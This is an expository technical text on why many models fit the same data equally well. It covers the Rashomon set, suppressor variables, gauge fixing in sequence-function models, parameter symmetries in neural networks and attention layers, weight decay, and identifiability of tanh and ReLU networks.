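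The near-optimal set also changes with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times and found from ten to more than ten thousand near-optimal decision trees per resample. The importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good models did not need it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good model seemed to need it.

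Their alternative is to calculate, for each resample, the share of near-optimal models in which a variable's importance is at most k, and then average these shares over the resamples. Doing this for every k gives a distribution of importance. They applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells and 100 candidate variables to find which genes predict high viral RNA levels. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4 per cent probability of importance above zero, although the simple range of importance included zero in 96.2 per cent of the resamples. The 78.4 per cent describes near-optimal models across resampled data, not the probability that the gene affects the virus.

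### A predictor that only removes noise

Even if every near-optimal model has almost the same weights, those weights may not show which predictors are related to the outcome. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and y is the signal. The weights (1, −1) predict y perfectly because x₁ − x₂ = y. If the signal and the noise vary independently, no other weights do so, yet x₂ on its own contains no information about y. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

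Suppose the signal and the noise both have variance 1. x₂ alone predicts no better than a constant, while x₁ alone gets a weight of ½ and leaves a mean squared error of 0.5. Using both reduces the error to zero. Adding x₂ therefore improves the model even though x₂ is unrelated to the outcome.

The near-optimal set does not reveal this. With a margin of 0.01, w₂ stays between −1.14 and −0.86, so all good models give x₂ a large negative weight. Dong and Rudin's measure does not reveal it either, because the best model's reliance is 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The size of the weight does not help, because if x₂ recorded the noise at a tenth of its strength, its weight would be −10, ten times the size of the weight on x₁. The sign may not help either. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, describes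 a variant in which the first input is the signal minus the noise, so both weights are 1.

A sparsity penalty such as the lasso may not remove a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the best predictions may require a suppressor. In our example, a lasso with a small penalty would keep x₂ because dropping it would greatly increase the error.

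Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) discuss what this means for brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. A large weight on a recording site is poor evidence that the function originates there, since the model may use that site only to cancel noise from elsewhere.

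Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into a pattern that shows how each input varies with the model's output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives the formula for one output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)).

In our example the output is the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the suppressor gets zero. The same paper shows that permutation importance, which measures the loss after shuffling an input, still assigns importance to a suppressor that correlates with the informative input.

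The pattern describes which inputs vary with the model's output in the data, including inputs that the model doesn't use when it calculates that output from the weights. In the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.99, a model with weights (1, 0) outputs just x₁. Its pattern is (1, 0.99), even though the model ignores x₂.

Mixing up these two questions can mislead an auditor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that an attribution method may assign high importance to a protected attribute, such as sex, because the model uses it to subtract related variation from other inputs. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the model treats the attribute itself as evidence about the outcome.

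### Conventions in sequence models

Biologists often use linear models to predict a measurable property of a DNA or protein sequence, such as how strongly it binds to another molecule. An additive one-hot model has an intercept and, at each position, one weight for every possible letter. To make a prediction, it adds the intercept to the weights of the letters that are present:

f(s) = θ₀ + θ₁(s₁) + … + θ_L(s_L).

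Because every sequence has exactly one letter at each position, we can add 1 to all the weights at a position and subtract 1 from the intercept without changing any prediction. Even measurements of every possible sequence would therefore not determine the individual parameters. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes "gauge freedoms", a term from physics. Gauge fixing means adding a convention that selects one parameter setting from each set of equivalent ones.

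Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, explain the procedure with sequences of a single letter, A or B:

1. Start with any parameters that give the right predictions. With (θ₀, θ_A, θ_B) = (0, 0, 2), the prediction is 0 for A and 2 for B.
2. Write down all the equivalent settings. Here they are (z, −z, 2 − z) for any number z.
3. Choose a convention. The zero-sum gauge requires the weights at each position to add up to zero.
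4. Solve for the setting that satisfies it. Setting −z + (2 − z) = 0 gives z = 1, so the parameters become (1, −1, 1).

The predictions are still 0 and 2, but the parameters have a new meaning. The intercept is now the average over the two sequences, and each weight is a deviation from that average. Other conventions give other readings of the same model:

| Convention | Intercept | Weight of A | Weight of B | What a weight means |
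|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 | −1 | 1 | difference from the average |
| A as reference | 0 | 0 | 2 | change from A |
| B as reference | 2 | −2 | 0 | change from B |
| Smallest sum of squares | 2/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 | no simple meaning |

B may have a weight of zero only because the analyst chose it as the reference, so a zero weight does not show that B has no effect.

A ridge penalty also sets a convention, often without the analyst noticing, because fitting minimises the penalty among parameter values that give the same predictions. If we penalise all three parameters equally, we minimise z² + z² + (2 − z)², which gives z = 2/3 and the last row of the table. If we leave the intercept unpenalised, as many programs do, we minimise z² + (2 − z)² and get the zero-sum row. A software setting can therefore change the weight of B from 4/3 to 1. These figures are for a very weak penalty. A stronger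 one also changes the predictions, which gauge fixing never does.

Posfai and colleagues show that any squared penalty that is strictly convex in the parameters leads to a particular gauge. Martí-Gómez and colleagues note that the standard penalty gives the gauge with the smallest sum of squared parameters, but researchers usually want to interpret their models in the zero-sum gauge or relative to a reference sequence. They therefore recommend fixing the gauge after training, even if a penalty has already made the parameters unique.

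The choice of convention matters more in models with weights for pairs of letters. Posfai and colleagues fitted such a model to measurements of how well GB1, part of a bacterial protein, binds to an antibody. The measurements cover nearly all 160,000 variants that differ at four positions. The model has 2,481 parameters, but its predictions determine only 2,243 independent combinations of them. In the zero-sum gauge, the intercept is the average predicted score of all variants, −4.68. If the natural sequence is the reference, it is that sequence's predicted score, −0.21.

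An analyst must choose what to compare the natural sequence with before working out how much of its advantage comes from interactions between positions. In the zero-sum gauge, pair weights account for 2.15 of the 4.47 points by which its score exceeds the average. If the natural sequence is itself the reference, all the weights for its own letters and pairs are zero.

We can also choose a convention that focuses on part of the landscape. Changing position 54 to the amino acid glycine has little effect when averaged over variants with glycine at position 41, but is harmful when averaged over another group of strongly binding variants. Posfai and colleagues also simplified the model by deleting all its pair weights after fixing the gauge in different ways. Each simplified model was most accurate in the region its gauge was chosen for. The effect of deleting weights therefore depends on the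 gauge, because the gauge affects how much those weights contribute to the prediction.

The direct way to change a model's gauge is to multiply its list of parameters by a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which becomes impractical above about ten thousand parameters. The Python package GaugeFixer, which Martí-Gómez and colleagues released in 2026, avoids building this matrix by applying a small matrix for each position in turn. It can process models with millions of parameters in seconds.

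Martí-Gómez and colleagues used it on a model of the Shine–Dalgarno sequence, a stretch of bacterial RNA that helps the ribosome find the start codon, where it begins making protein. The model has 1,953,125 parameters but describes only 262,144 possible sequences, so it has nearly 1.7 million independent gauge freedoms. They chose a separate gauge for each possible position of the motif AGGAG. In each gauge, the intercept is the average activity of sequences with the motif at that position. This average was highest when the motif started 12 or 11 letters before the start codon, and much lower at nine letters. The effects of mutations in the motif were similar across positions but weaker at the two extremes.

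Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025) argue in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* that using a model without gauge freedoms can make the parameters harder to interpret. With three letters, for example, we can encode A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (−1, −1). Two weights and an intercept then describe the three predictions uniquely, but C has no weight of its own. In many models, and possibly in all but trivial ones, parameters that represent the effects of individual letters require gauge freedoms. The easiest parameters to interpret may therefore be ones that the predictions do not fully determine.

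### What all good models share

Some quantities are the same in every equivalent setting, so an analyst can interpret them without choosing a convention. In a linear model, a weighted sum a·θ has this property exactly when a·g = 0 for every gauge freedom g. In the two-letter example, g = (1, −1, −1). The difference θ_B − θ_A meets this condition and equals 2 in all four rows of the table, but θ_B alone does not meet it. Posfai and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how the protein CRP binds to the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*. They show the model's weights in three gauges, and the difference between the weights of any two letters at the same position is the same in all three.

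Across near-optimal models, a quantity must vary little enough to support the intended claim. Gauge fixing does not ensure this. Posfai and colleagues distinguish gauge freedoms from "sloppy modes", directions in which the predictions do change but the data constrain the parameters only weakly. In the correlated pair, the difference w₁ − w₂ is a sloppy mode. With a margin of 0.01, it ranges from −1.41 to 1.41, while the sum stays close to 1.

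Predictions may also be stable for some inputs but not others. At the input (1, 1), all the near-optimal models of the pair predict between 0.90 and 1.10, but at (1, −1) their predictions range from −1.41 to 1.41. Inputs like the second hardly ever occur in the data, but someone could produce one by changing one predictor while holding the other fixed, and the near-optimal models' predictions of the result would differ widely.

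The covariance of each input with the model's output is much more stable. For linear models with squared error and predictors of mean 0 and variance 1, it differs from its value in the best model by at most √ε, however strongly the predictors correlate. The bound holds because the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at most ε. For the correlated pair and a margin of ε = 0.01, both covariances stay between about 0.90 and 1.10, even though either weight may be negative. In the suppressor example, the covariance of x₂ with the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while its weight stays near −1. Both quantities are stable, but the weight means that accurate models subtract x₂, while the covariance means that x₂ has almost no association with their predictions.

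## Why does neural network training have many global optima?

The training loss of a neural network usually has many minimisers because different weights can produce the same function, and different functions can fit the same training data. People often attribute this to the loss being non-convex, but non-convexity alone doesn't explain it, since a non-convex loss can have a single minimiser.

### Non-convexity is not the cause

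The function f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x is not convex. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) points out that its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, equals −4 at x = π/2. Yet x = 0 is the only minimiser, because x² is positive everywhere else.

Gradient descent cannot get stuck elsewhere either. The derivative is 2x + 3 sin 2x, which is zero only when 2x = −3 sin 2x. For positive x, this requires sin 2x to be negative, so 2x must exceed π. But −3 sin 2x is at most 3, so the two sides cannot be equal. The same argument covers negative x.

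Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, use this function to illustrate a condition that can replace strong convexity in many proofs. The condition requires that, for some μ > 0,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*)

at every x, where f* is the lowest value of f. If the gradient is zero, f(x) must equal f*, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The condition does not require the minimiser to be unique. If we replace x in the formula with max(0, |x| − 1), the condition still holds, but every point from −1 to 1 is now a minimiser.

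A change of coordinates can also make a non-convex function convex, but an invertible one cannot change the number of minimisers. For example, x² + 3 sin²x becomes the convex function z² if z is its square root, taken with the same sign as x, and this change of coordinates is smooth and invertible. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove that a similar change of coordinates exists for every smooth function on Euclidean space that meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and has one minimiser. The loss ½(ab − 2)² has infinitely many minimisers, and would still have infinitely many after any such change.

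### Parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, like the gauge freedoms of sequence models. Which symmetries a network has depends mainly on its nonlinear function σ. Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + c). For any permutation matrix P, the change

W₁ → PW₁, c → Pc, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

reorders the neurons along with their weights. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and PᵀP is the identity, so the output stays the same. There are h! such orderings.

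If σ is tanh, we can also flip signs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), neuron j contributes the same amount after the change

(a_j, w_j, c_j) → (−a_j, −w_j, −c_j).

We can flip each neuron independently, which gives 2^h combinations. A network with three tanh neurons therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings, if no neuron's weights are all zero and no two neurons have identical or exactly opposite weights. With 100 neurons the number is about 10^188, and in deeper networks the counts for the layers multiply.

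A ReLU network has no sign flips, but σ(tz) = tσ(z) for any positive t, so we can rescale a neuron:

(a_j, w_j, c_j) → (a_j/t, tw_j, tc_j).

Each neuron has its own scaling factor t, so the equivalent settings form a continuous set with at least h dimensions. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) use this in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* to correct the usual measure of a network's size. With S parameters and H neurons that can be rescaled, the functions a network can represent vary in at most S − H independent ways. Permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries that apply across the whole parameter space in a sufficiently regular way, although particular functions may have other equivalent weights.

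Linear layers with no σ between them allow much more freedom. For any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x.

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the first hidden neuron computes x₁. If G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), that neuron computes x₁ + x₂ instead, and the second layer subtracts x₂ to recover x₁. Zhao and colleagues give a rule that covers all these cases: G yields a symmetry if applying it before σ has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after σ. Permutations satisfy this condition for any σ that treats all neurons alike, sign flips satisfy it for tanh, and positive rescalings for ReLU.

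The extra freedom also makes it harder to predict where training ends. In the model y = abx, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, which determines the sizes of both weights once ab = 2. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has four independent directions of symmetry, but *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that training conserves only three independent quantities. If the data determine an invertible product W₂W₁, these three quantities narrow the possible endpoints to a curve, not a single point.

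Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have similar symmetries in their attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text. An attention head takes a row vector x_m for each position m and computes a score for each pair of positions:

(x_mW_Q)(x_nW_K)ᵀ/√d.

Here x_mW_Q is the query, x_nW_K is the key, and both have length d. The scores depend only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so for any invertible matrix G, the change W_Q → W_QG⁻¹, W_K → W_KGᵀ leaves them the same. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs a weighted sum of the vectors x_nW_VW_O, so the change W_V → W_VG⁻¹, W_O → GW_O leaves the output the same. Reordering the heads gives more parameter settings that compute the same function.

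Many language models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, which removes most of the freedom to change the query and key weights without changing the attention scores. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that a further rotation preserves the scores only if it rotates each pair separately. When the queries and keys have d = 128 coordinates, this leaves only 64 of the 8,128 dimensions of rotation. Stretching a pair in the queries and shrinking it by the same factor in the keys also preserves the scores. This position encoding does not affect the value–output symmetry.

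If a network has more neurons than its function requires, the extra ones create further symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. When two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 1 and 2 can become 101 and −98 without changing the output. If the sum is zero, the neurons cancel out, and their shared incoming weights can change freely. Even tanh networks can therefore have continuous families of equivalent parameter settings.

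Some losses also have symmetries that change the function the model computes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = Wx with a loss that depends only on the inner products f(x)·f(x′) between outputs. Rotating W rotates every output but preserves these inner products, so the rotated model computes a different function with the same loss.

### Why averaging rules out convexity

Permutation symmetry usually makes the loss non-convex. Suppose the loss were convex, and take a minimiser θ together with all its permuted copies. The minimisers of a convex loss form a convex set, so the average of the copies would also be a minimiser. But averaging over all orderings gives every neuron the same weights, namely the means w̄, c̄ and ā over the neurons of θ. The averaged network computes

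hāσ(w̄·x + c̄),

which is a single neuron's output multiplied by a constant. The loss therefore cannot be convex unless some network with identical hidden neurons also reaches the lowest loss.

For example, the function |x| fits the examples (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two ReLU neurons can compute it as σ(x) + σ(−x). Swapping the neurons gives an equally good setting. Averaging the two settings makes both incoming weights zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere and its squared loss is 1. No other network of identical ReLU neurons can fit these examples either, because its output cannot fall and then rise as x increases.

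The model y = abx has only one neuron, but swapping a and b also preserves the product. If the data require ab = 2, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both minimisers. Their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), is not a minimiser because its product is 2.25, so the loss is not convex. This is true even though the minimiser (√2, √2) is unchanged by the swap.

Sign flips give an even stronger result for tanh networks. Averaging a network with the copy in which every neuron is flipped sets all the hidden neurons' weights to zero, so the output is constant. The loss is therefore non-convex whenever no constant prediction is optimal. Averaging rescaled copies of a ReLU network can also change its output. In our one-neuron model, the settings (4, ½) and (1, 2) both have product 2, but their midpoint, (2.5, 1.25), has product 3.125.

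Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between two permuted versions of a larger trained network tends to cross a region of high loss. In *From Symmetry to Geometry*, Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) also attribute the non-convexity of many problems in statistics and signal processing to symmetry, but they point out that a symmetric loss can be convex, as ½‖z‖² is. Rotations leave both this loss and its only minimiser, the origin, unchanged, so averaging the minimiser's rotated copies gives the origin again.

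### When parameters outnumber the data

Even if we count equivalent parameter settings as one, a network may have many optima because the data do not determine its function. Suppose a network has N parameters and one output, and fits n examples exactly. Each example imposes one equation, f_θ(x_i) = y_i, which usually removes one dimension from the set of possible settings.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) describes the global optima of networks with a smooth activation function and more parameters (N) than training examples (n). If any parameter settings have zero squared loss, they form a smooth set of dimension N − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs. For example, the model y = abx has two parameters, so fitting the single example x = 1, y = 2 leaves a one-dimensional set of solutions, the hyperbola ab = 2.

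The small change to the desired outputs is necessary in exceptional cases. If the desired output is 0, the solutions of ab = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin, where the set is not smooth. Changing the output to 0.001 turns the lines into a hyperbola. Cooper's proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that almost all choices of desired outputs avoid such crossings.

Having more parameters than examples does not guarantee that any setting fits. The model y = abcx has three parameters, but it cannot fit the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), because they do not lie on one line through the origin. Cooper shows that a fit always exists if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and σ is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. With one hidden layer, we can construct the fit as follows:

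1. Choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, and sort the examples by position.
2. Give neuron j a threshold just before example j, so that it is active only for that example and later ones.
3. Set the outgoing weights one at a time. Each new weight corrects the output for the next example without affecting earlier ones.

Such a network with ten inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 12,001 parameters, including a bias on the output. If it fits 1,000 examples, the zero-loss set generically has 11,001 dimensions. If a network has several outputs, each example imposes one equation per output. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension for this case and predicts that networks much narrower than the construction requires can fit the data exactly.

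Cooper also describes the curvature of the loss at these minimisers. Where the equations are independent, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and N − n zero eigenvalues. For y = abx at (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola. In experiments on small trained networks, most eigenvalues were likewise close to zero.

Zero-loss networks can disagree away from the training data. With ReLU neurons, the function

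f(x) = σ(x) + kσ(x − 1)

fits the examples (0, 0) and (1, 1) for every k, since the second neuron is inactive at both inputs. At x = 2 it predicts 2 + k, which can be any number. Adding an example at x = 2 would determine k. More data can therefore rule out some of the functions that fit, but cannot remove parameter symmetries.

Theiss and colleagues found such disagreement after training. They trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights produced six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that computed different functions. Two neurons can compute either |x₁ − x₂| or σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both are correct on all four binary inputs, but at (½, ½) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

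If a network has more neurons than it needs, it may have a continuous set of minimisers even when the data fully determine the function. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a student network trained to imitate a teacher network. Each network sums the outputs of its ReLU neurons, with no outgoing weights. If the student has the same number n of neurons as the teacher, there are exactly n! isolated global minima. If it has more, there are infinitely many, because several student neurons can add up to one teacher neuron.

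*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one neuron can join all the permuted copies of a solution into a single connected set. The spare neuron can copy another neuron's incoming weights, then gradually take over its outgoing weight. This leaves the other neuron spare, and repeating the process reorders the neurons without raising the loss. In the paper's experiment, all 50 ten-neuron student networks reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶ when trained to match a four-neuron teacher network.

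These counts assume a loss, such as squared error, that reaches zero at an exact fit. Classification networks usually minimise a logistic loss. This loss has no minimiser if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, as in logistic regression on separable data. Adding a penalty on the weights usually gives it a minimiser.

### What weight decay changes

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, as ridge regression does. A parameter symmetry then leaves the penalized loss unchanged only if it also preserves the sum of squared weights. In the table, G is orthogonal if GᵀG is the identity, which means that G only rotates or reflects vectors.

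| Symmetry | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or attention heads | every order | every order |
| Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron | either sign | either sign |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | any t > 0 | one best scale |
| Matrices between linear layers, or value and output | any invertible G | only orthogonal G |

Rescaling a ReLU neuron by t makes its penalty proportional to a²/t² + t²(‖w‖² + c²). This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so the outgoing weight then has the same magnitude as the vector of incoming weights and bias. The penalty does not eliminate the 48 copies of a three-neuron tanh network, because reordering neurons and flipping signs leave the squares of the weights unchanged.

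For y = abx with one example, x = 1 and y = 2, the penalised loss is

½(ab − 2)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

If λ is below 2, the regularised loss has minimisers at a = b = √(2 − λ) and a = b = −√(2 − λ). With λ = 0.5, two points replace the hyperbola of minimisers, at about (1.22, 1.22) and (−1.22, −1.22). *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes the same change in a model with one input and one hidden neuron.

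At λ = 2 the two points meet at the origin, which is then the only minimiser. The product ab equals 2 − λ until it reaches zero, as a lasso weight would. This is because (λ/2)(a² + b²) equals λ|ab| when the two weights have the same size. Ridge regression on y = wx gives w = 2/(1 + λ), which is never zero. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) explains more generally how symmetry allows finite weight decay to favour sparse solutions.

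When a ReLU network has spare neurons, its optimal weights can still vary continuously. We can split one balanced neuron into two copies, multiplying all the weights by s in one and by √(1 − s²) in the other, for any s between 0 and 1. The copies' outputs and penalties then add up to those of the original neuron. Neurons whose outputs cancel cannot appear at a global optimum, because removing them would lower the penalty without changing the function.

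In linear networks, weight decay can make some features of the solution meaningful even though individual neurons are not. A linear autoencoder compresses its inputs into k hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. Without a penalty, it learns the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most variation in the data, but not the separate principal directions within it. Kunin and colleagues prove that weight decay makes these directions recoverable from the weights by a singular value decomposition, although the hidden neurons can still be any rotation of them. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes this freedom by penalising each hidden neuron with a different strength, which leaves only sign flips. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds that weight decay has the same effect in deep linear networks, where it restricts the possible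 transformations of each hidden layer from invertible matrices to orthogonal ones.

In an attention head with value vectors of length 128, invertible matrices give 16,384 dimensions of freedom, and weight decay reduces these to 8,128 dimensions of rotations. Bento and Seabra use this remaining freedom to make models easier to compress. They rotate the internal activations of Llama 2 7B so that a few very large values do not dominate. At full precision, the rotated model and a model given the same extra training without rotation both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08. After they rounded the weights to four bits, the perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. Parameter settings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can therefore perform very differently after rounding.

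Weight decay can also remove the minimum. Batch normalisation standardises a neuron's input across a batch of examples, so multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number does not change the output. Shrinking those weights always reduces the penalty, but the standardised input is undefined when they are zero, so in this exact form the penalised loss has no minimiser.

### Many optima without bad local minima

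A bad local minimum is a setting that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Having many global minima does not imply having any bad ones, and a loss with only one global minimum may still have bad ones:

| Loss | Global minimisers | Bad local minima |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 3 sin²x | one | none |
| x² + 10 sin²x | one | two, near x = ±2.84 |
| ½(ab − 2)² | infinitely many | none |
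| ½(aσ(b) − 2)², where σ is ReLU | infinitely many | wherever b < 0 |

In the last row, every negative b gives an output of 0 and a loss of 2. Small changes to a or b do not change the loss, so gradient descent cannot leave this region. The settings with b > 0 and ab = 2 have zero loss.

Matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix M by a product UVᵀ of smaller ones, is a larger example with many global minima and no bad local ones. Suppose M has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and U and V are single columns u and v. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of M − uvᵀ. Its gradient is zero in three cases:

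- The product uvᵀ reproduces the entry 2 and has zeros elsewhere. The loss is ½, the lowest possible.
- The product reproduces the entry 1 and has zeros elsewhere. The loss is 2.
- Both columns are zero. The loss is 2.5.

Only the settings that reproduce the entry 2 are local minima. When the product reproduces the entry 1 instead, as with u = v = (0, 1), changing both columns to (ε, 1) gives a loss of 2 − ε² + ½ε⁴, which is lower than 2 for small nonzero ε. When both columns are zero, changing them to (ε, 0) also lowers the loss. The global minimisers include u = (s, 0), v = (2/s, 0) for every nonzero s, but all of them give the same product uvᵀ.

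Linear autoencoders behave similarly. Kunin and colleagues show that the reconstruction error has a unique minimum if the data vary by a different amount in each principal direction and we describe a solution by its subspace instead of its weights. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proves that deep linear networks trained with squared loss also have no bad local minima. Zhang and colleagues find that, in several other problems, the local minimisers are symmetric copies of the true solution and the loss curves downwards in directions that break the symmetry. They stress that proofs exist only for particular problems and that other symmetric losses do have bad local minima.

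*Learning one hidden layer neural networks with landscape design* (2018) studies a nonlinear network for which the usual squared loss has bad local minima, and designs a replacement loss whose local minima are all global. These minima still give the true weights only up to a fixed transformation and a permutation of the hidden units. The permutation remains because any loss that depends only on the network's function has the same value when the hidden units are reordered.

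## How far does a network's function determine its weights?

Reordering and rescaling neurons gives many weight settings that compute the same function, and there may be other symmetries that do the same. A list of these symmetries is complete if any two networks with the same function differ only by symmetries on the list. For tanh networks, the known list is complete apart from exceptions that are easy to describe. ReLU networks have other weight settings that compute the same function, and nobody has fully classified these for deep networks. Complete answers exist for single attention layers and for some simplified deep attention models.

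### Tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer of the same size compute the same function, they differ only in the order and signs of their hidden neurons. This holds when every hidden neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight, and no two have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. A network with three hidden neurons that meets these conditions therefore has exactly 48 equivalent weight settings.

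Vlačić and Bölcskei explain why this holds by letting the input be a complex number, an approach that the mathematician Charles Fefferman pioneered. With one input t, the neuron a tanh(wt + c) becomes infinite wherever wt + c = iπ(k + ½) for an integer k. These points, called poles, lie π/|w| apart on the vertical line through t = −c/w in the complex plane. For example, the neuron 3 tanh(2t − 4) has poles π/2 apart on the vertical line through t = 2, so c/w = −2 and |w| = 2. Close to a pole p, the function behaves like 1.5/(t − p), which gives a/w = 1.5. Only 3 tanh(2t − 4) and −3 tanh(−2t + 4) fit these facts, and they differ by a sign flip.

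When a network has several neurons, their poles might cancel. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero everywhere, so all the poles in it must cancel. On each vertical line, the neurons with the largest |w| have the poles nearest the real axis, and neurons with smaller |w| have no poles that close. Only a neuron with the same |w| and c/w can cancel such a pole, so its incoming weight and bias must be the same up to sign. Neither network contains two neurons that match in this way, so each neuron's match must be in the other network.

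Fefferman proved the first result for networks with several layers, and published on the problem with Scott Markel in 1993 and alone in 1994. Close to a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to a second-layer neuron grows without limit and passes through infinitely many poles of tanh. The second layer's poles therefore pile up around those of the first, in a pattern that encodes the architecture and the weights. His proof required every neuron to connect to every neuron in the next layer, and all biases within a layer to be nonzero and different. It also excluded weights whose ratios are simple fractions. For example, if two weights lead from the same neuron into a layer of three, their ratio must not be a fraction with a denominator of 900 or less.

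Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these restrictions. Their theorem covers networks with missing connections and with connections that skip layers. It requires only that every neuron contributes to the output and that no two neurons with the same inputs have identical or opposite weights and biases.

Other nonlinearities allow much more freedom. A clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1),

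so two neurons can replace one, and two more can replace either of those, without end. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that identities of this kind, which involve a single layer, account for all equivalent networks exactly when no network that they cannot simplify outputs zero everywhere. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not.

### Why ReLU networks are harder

A network's function determines less about the weights of a ReLU neuron aσ(wx + c). For example, 3σ(2x − 4) has a kink at x = 2, where its slope changes by 6. The kink determines that c/w = −2 and a|w| = 6, but w and c can still be multiplied by any positive number if a is divided by the same number. The kink also doesn't determine on which side the neuron is active. Since σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, a neuron and its mirror image have the same kink and differ only by a linear function.

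If the linear functions from several neurons cancel, we can flip all those neurons at once. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give the example

σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1.

Both sides fall to zero at x = 0, stay there until x = 1 and then rise. The output bias is 0 on the left and −1 on the right. Reordering and rescaling never change the output bias, so these networks are not equivalent in the usual sense.

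For one hidden layer and one output, flipping a set of neurons adds a linear function whose slope is the sum of a_jw_j over the set. If this sum is zero, the added function is a constant, which the output bias can cancel. Stock and Gribonval call a network irreducible if the sum is nonzero for every nonempty set of neurons. A single neuron with an outgoing weight of zero violates this condition. Its incoming weights can take any values because its output is multiplied by zero.

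The other exception in a shallow network is a pair of twins, neurons whose incoming weights and biases are proportional. With opposite signs, they can cancel each other's kinks:

x = σ(x − t) − σ(t − x) + t

for every t, so a continuous family of networks computes the identity function. Stock and Gribonval prove that a network with one hidden layer is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling from some bounded set of inputs exactly when it is irreducible and has no twins. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability one.

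Whether a network's function determines its weights can depend on whether the inputs are bounded. Two ReLU neurons compute |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). Although both switch at x = 0, no other pair computes |x| on the whole line, except by reordering and rescaling these two. But the network 2σ(x) − σ(x + R) + R also equals |x| between −R and R, and differs from it only below −R.

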